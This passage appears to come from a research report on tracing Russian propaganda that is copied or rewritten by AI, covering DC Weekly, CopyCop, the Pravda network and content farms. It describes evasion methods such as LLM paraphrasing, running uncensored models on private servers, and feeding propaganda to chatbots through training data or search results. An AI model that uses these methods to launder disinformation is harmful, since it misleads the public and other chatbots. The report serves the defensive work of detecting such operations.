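All of these studies came from the organisations that built the tool or from people who worked with them. Published investigations by anyone else are hard to find, including in 2025 and 2026. Bellingcat's toolkit entry cites Silverman's review but no outside investigation. Reporters may be using the tool to find initial leads without crediting it, but there is no public record of how well it works for people who did not design it.

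The Alliance for Securing Democracy itself used a different method for a later study of RT and the Russian state outlet Sputnik in seven languages. It examined the links that the outlets' official X and Telegram accounts posted in 2024, and found 308 that led to mirror sites, duplicate accounts or podcasts. When an outlet advertises its own mirrors, following its links is more direct than searching for copies of its text.

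*SWARM* (2026), an independent study by a team from the Weizenbaum Institute, Oxford and Bern, tested how much a list of suspect domains can catch. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the marked results, because many were on mainstream sites. The Laundromat can find a copied RT article on a mainstream site, but it would miss a column that made RT's argument in new words. Language models that classified pages by their content did better than the blocklist. The best scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. Smaller models often misclassified pages that merely discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

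## Machine-rewritten and AI-generated news sites

Most sites that copy RT keep its wording, but the network of fake American local news sites that ASD found in January 2023 sometimes changed it. One of them, Little Rock AR News, mixed Arkansas politics and sport with world news from RT. In its copy of RT's article about Edward Snowden and President Biden's documents, "classified materials" became "delicate supplies". Schafer and colleagues think a machine made the changes, which look like the work of software that replaces words with synonyms regardless of context.

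The article's supposed author was Judy Allen, a "research journalist" who published dozens of articles a day. A reverse image search for her portrait found no match, and the researchers thought it probably came from a generative adversarial network, an older type of AI that can make realistic faces of people who don't exist. Another site in the network, Albuquerque Breaking News, ran the same altered text under another invented name, Jacqueline Aguilera.

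Two other fake local outlets in the RT study show no sign of AI use. Kigali Daily News, supposedly based in Rwanda, copied its section on the war in Ukraine word for word from RT. It credited every article there to one reporter, "Esha Saxena Mandala", whose photo was available on several stock image sites. The San Francisco Telegraph credited RT's articles to itself rather than to an invented reporter. The Alliance for Securing Democracy nevertheless listed both sites under the heading "AI-generated journalists and faux-local news sites" when it launched the tool.

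A fake author doesn't affect the text search. Kigali Daily News had an average match score above 80% because its text came from RT. Rewording, however, makes copied text harder to match.

### What rewriting does to a match score

RT's headline was "Snowden identifies 'real scandal' regarding Biden docs". Little Rock AR News changed it to "Snowden reveals 'actual scandal' round Biden docs". The headlines are 54 and 49 characters long and, ignoring capital letters, have 38 matching characters under the standard formula, so the score is 76/103, or 74%. Most of the match comes from the names and the word "scandal", which the rewrite kept. "Classified materials" and "delicate supplies", which have no word in common, score only about a third.

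A 74% score is high enough to interest an investigator, but a site with only one such link would not have met the cut-off in either the RT study or the 2024 election dashboard.

A full paraphrase scores much lower. If a site had changed the headline to "Whistleblower calls secrecy the bigger problem", the score would be about 34%, and even that would come from coincidental matches, such as the "bi" in both "Biden" and "bigger". Two unrelated headlines could easily score as much. Translation has a similar effect, except that names may still match if both languages use the same alphabet.

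The tool may not score the page at all if the search engines don't return it. Bing returned the Little Rock copy as its third result, but that article had kept much of RT's wording. Schafer and colleagues said in 2024 that they would try to make future versions of the tool better at finding translated and heavily altered articles.

Rewriting can sometimes help investigators find copies. The Little Rock and Albuquerque sites had the same altered text, so a search for one would match the other almost perfectly, and few honest articles about Biden's documents would mention "delicate supplies". But this only works if the sites share a rewrite, and a language model can easily produce a different version for every site.

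### DC Weekly before and after AI

Researchers were able to observe DC Weekly, a fake American news site, both before and after it switched from copying articles to rewriting them. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. Its stolen news made it look genuine, which helped the operation plant invented stories. Members of the US Congress repeated one of these, the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

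Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, they could trace every story to a small group of other websites, mostly RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. DC Weekly had copied the text word for word, apart from replacing some mentions of the source. From 20 September the wording was new, and searches for snippets of it returned nothing. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

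This is close to a direct test of the Laundromat's text search, which also begins by sending text to search engines. The search would probably have worked on DC Weekly's articles in August and failed on many of those in October. The researchers could still match many of the rewritten stories with their originals because they had the same facts, people, quotations and images, and came out on the same day.

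After it started using AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It had published less in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The site also drew on a wider range of sources, since a model could translate Russian state media or give a mainstream article the desired slant.

Wack and colleagues also report that the range of topics grew, with entropy, a measure of diversity, rising from 0.29 to 0.45. They call this almost double, but it is an increase of about 55%. Because they calculated entropy for each article and averaged the results, the increase shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more of them.

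To test whether quality suffered, the team surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The study covers only one site, and the researchers can't rule out that its operators changed other things at the same time. Still, rewriting seems to have hidden the source of the text with little or no loss of persuasiveness.

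### CopyCop

DC Weekly was part of a larger network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. The company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) connected DC Weekly with sites such as The Boston Times and The London Crier. By March 2024, these sites had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's. The network used language models to rewrite and translate news from outlets including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Russia, said he owned several of the sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

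The operators carelessly left the instruction to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" in more than 90 articles on one site. They also left Russian names on some image files, and the researchers traced these names to headlines on the Russian news site Gazeta.ru.

The network grew quickly after its exposure. In June 2024 Recorded Future (2024) found 120 new websites with more than 1,000 invented journalists. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports at least 300 more sites created between January and September 2025. By then the operators were probably running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on their own servers, so no AI company could cut off their access.

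Most of the output seems to be filler. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished news from elsewhere. Tracing those articles to their sources would often lead a researcher to an ordinary news outlet and reveal little about the site's purpose.

The sites continued to publish stray comments from the model. One article ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of these mistakes. These mistakes help investigators because the same leaked instruction may appear on many pages, and the Laundromat can search for it like any other text. But operators could remove such phrases with a simple filter.

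### AI content farms

State-linked networks are a small part of a much larger business. NewsGuard (2026) announced in March that it and Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had identified more than 3,000 AI content farms. According to The Decoder, the number had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year is an average of about 125 new sites a month, so either growth has sped up or detection has improved. Many of the farms exist to earn money from automated advertising.

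*He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a far higher count, with more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. The two counts evidently measure different things. NewsGuard lists a site only if it meets four criteria, including clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.

The growth of these farms creates more false leads for the Laundromat's users, because a farm that rewrites whatever is popular may pick up an RT story without any political purpose.

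### The Pravda network

The Pravda network shows that propagandists can also publish huge amounts of text without disguising it. Its sites automatically repost material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, much of it in translation. ASD used the Laundromat to study the network's Polish output before Poland's 2025 presidential election. For the German Marshall Fund's *New Proxy, Same as the Old Proxy*, ASD ran more than 3,500 Polish articles through the tool to find other sites with the same or nearly the same text.

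Translation was less of an obstacle than in the earlier study of Lega Artis, where researchers had to translate articles back into Russian. This time, the Pravda network had already produced a Polish text, which the tool could compare with other Polish pages. Three local sites had each published at least five near-identical articles. Lega Artis appeared four times, probably because it and Pravda had both republished stories from RIA Novosti.

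The copying went in both directions. One of the three sites, Nacjonalista, reposted articles from Geopolitika, a site affiliated with the Russian ultranationalist Aleksandr Dugin. Pravda and NewsFront, an outlet run by Russia's security service, copied original articles from the other two, Kresy and Myśl Polska. The researchers had to work out the direction themselves, since match scores don't show it.

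Some researchers suspect that the network's real target is AI chatbots, which may be trained on its articles or find them when they search the web. The German Marshall Fund suggests that the network makes Russian state views more visible to AI systems that would otherwise miss them, but the Fund did not test any chatbots.

There is better evidence that chatbots can use fake news sites in general. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers drew on fake local news sites of unknown origin that targeted key races for the US House of Representatives. Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. These were not Pravda sites, so the case shows only that this can happen and that a company can do something to prevent it. Publishing millions of articles would not guarantee influence over a chatbot that filters its sources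 well.

### Finding links without matching words

Rewriting an article doesn't hide the website's technical traces, which Recorded Future used to link the sites in the CopyCop network. DC Weekly shared a security certificate with another news site, Clear Story News, and with a server running Matomo, a program for counting visitors. Two more certificates each covered three other sites in the network. The researchers then tried different site numbers on the Matomo server and found that it was tracking twelve websites.

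The Laundromat's metadata search also compares certificates, so it could have found some of these links if a user had entered the right domains. But it could not have shown where the articles came from. Recorded Future notes that influence operations have begun to replace Google Analytics with tools such as Matomo that they can run themselves. If this continues, investigators will less often find a shared Google Analytics code, one of the Laundromat's strongest indicators.

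Images can also help trace rewritten articles, since DC Weekly kept the original pictures when it rewrote the text. The Alliance for Securing Democracy announced the Laundromat's image search in the summer of 2025. The tool sends a picture to Google's and Yandex's reverse image searches. For results that are not exact matches, it uses perceptual hashing, which reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture is resized or lightly edited. The tool keeps pictures whose fingerprints are more than 80% alike.

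The Alliance for Securing Democracy tested this with 239 pictures of Russian rockets, tanks and other hardware from Sputnik's photo library. The search found copied articles in several languages, including Arabic text that two Yemeni sites took from RT and Sputnik. Three matches also led to four Middle Eastern news sites that reposted RT in English. At least three of the four were already among the domains in the 2024 RT study.

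Image matches need more checking than text matches because many sites use Sputnik's photos legitimately. Heavy filters can also prevent the fingerprint from matching. The test did not include sites known to rewrite articles with AI, so it is unclear how well the search works on them. An operator could also evade the search by generating new pictures along with the new text.

The most direct way to detect rewritten text would be to compare texts by meaning. A language model can turn a passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. Software can then measure the angle between two embeddings, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Classified materials" and "secret documents" should score high even though they share no words. An article and its translation should also score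 high if the model was trained on several languages.

Inman (2025), in *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity*, tested the approach on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The scores generally agreed with the human ratings, with some misclassifications. Inman then used the approach to trace political narratives in tweets, which is easier than deciding whether one news article is a rewrite of another. Two reporters who cover the same press conference will produce articles with much the same meaning without copying each other, so a high score would need support from details such as shared quotations, images or mistakes.

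The Laundromat does not appear to have added embeddings or any other comparison by meaning. The January 2025 copy of the Alliance for Securing Democracy's guide describes only character matching for text, and Bellingcat's toolkit entry does not mention comparison by meaning either. Embeddings would also solve only part of the problem, because a search engine would still have to find a rewritten article before they could give it a high score.
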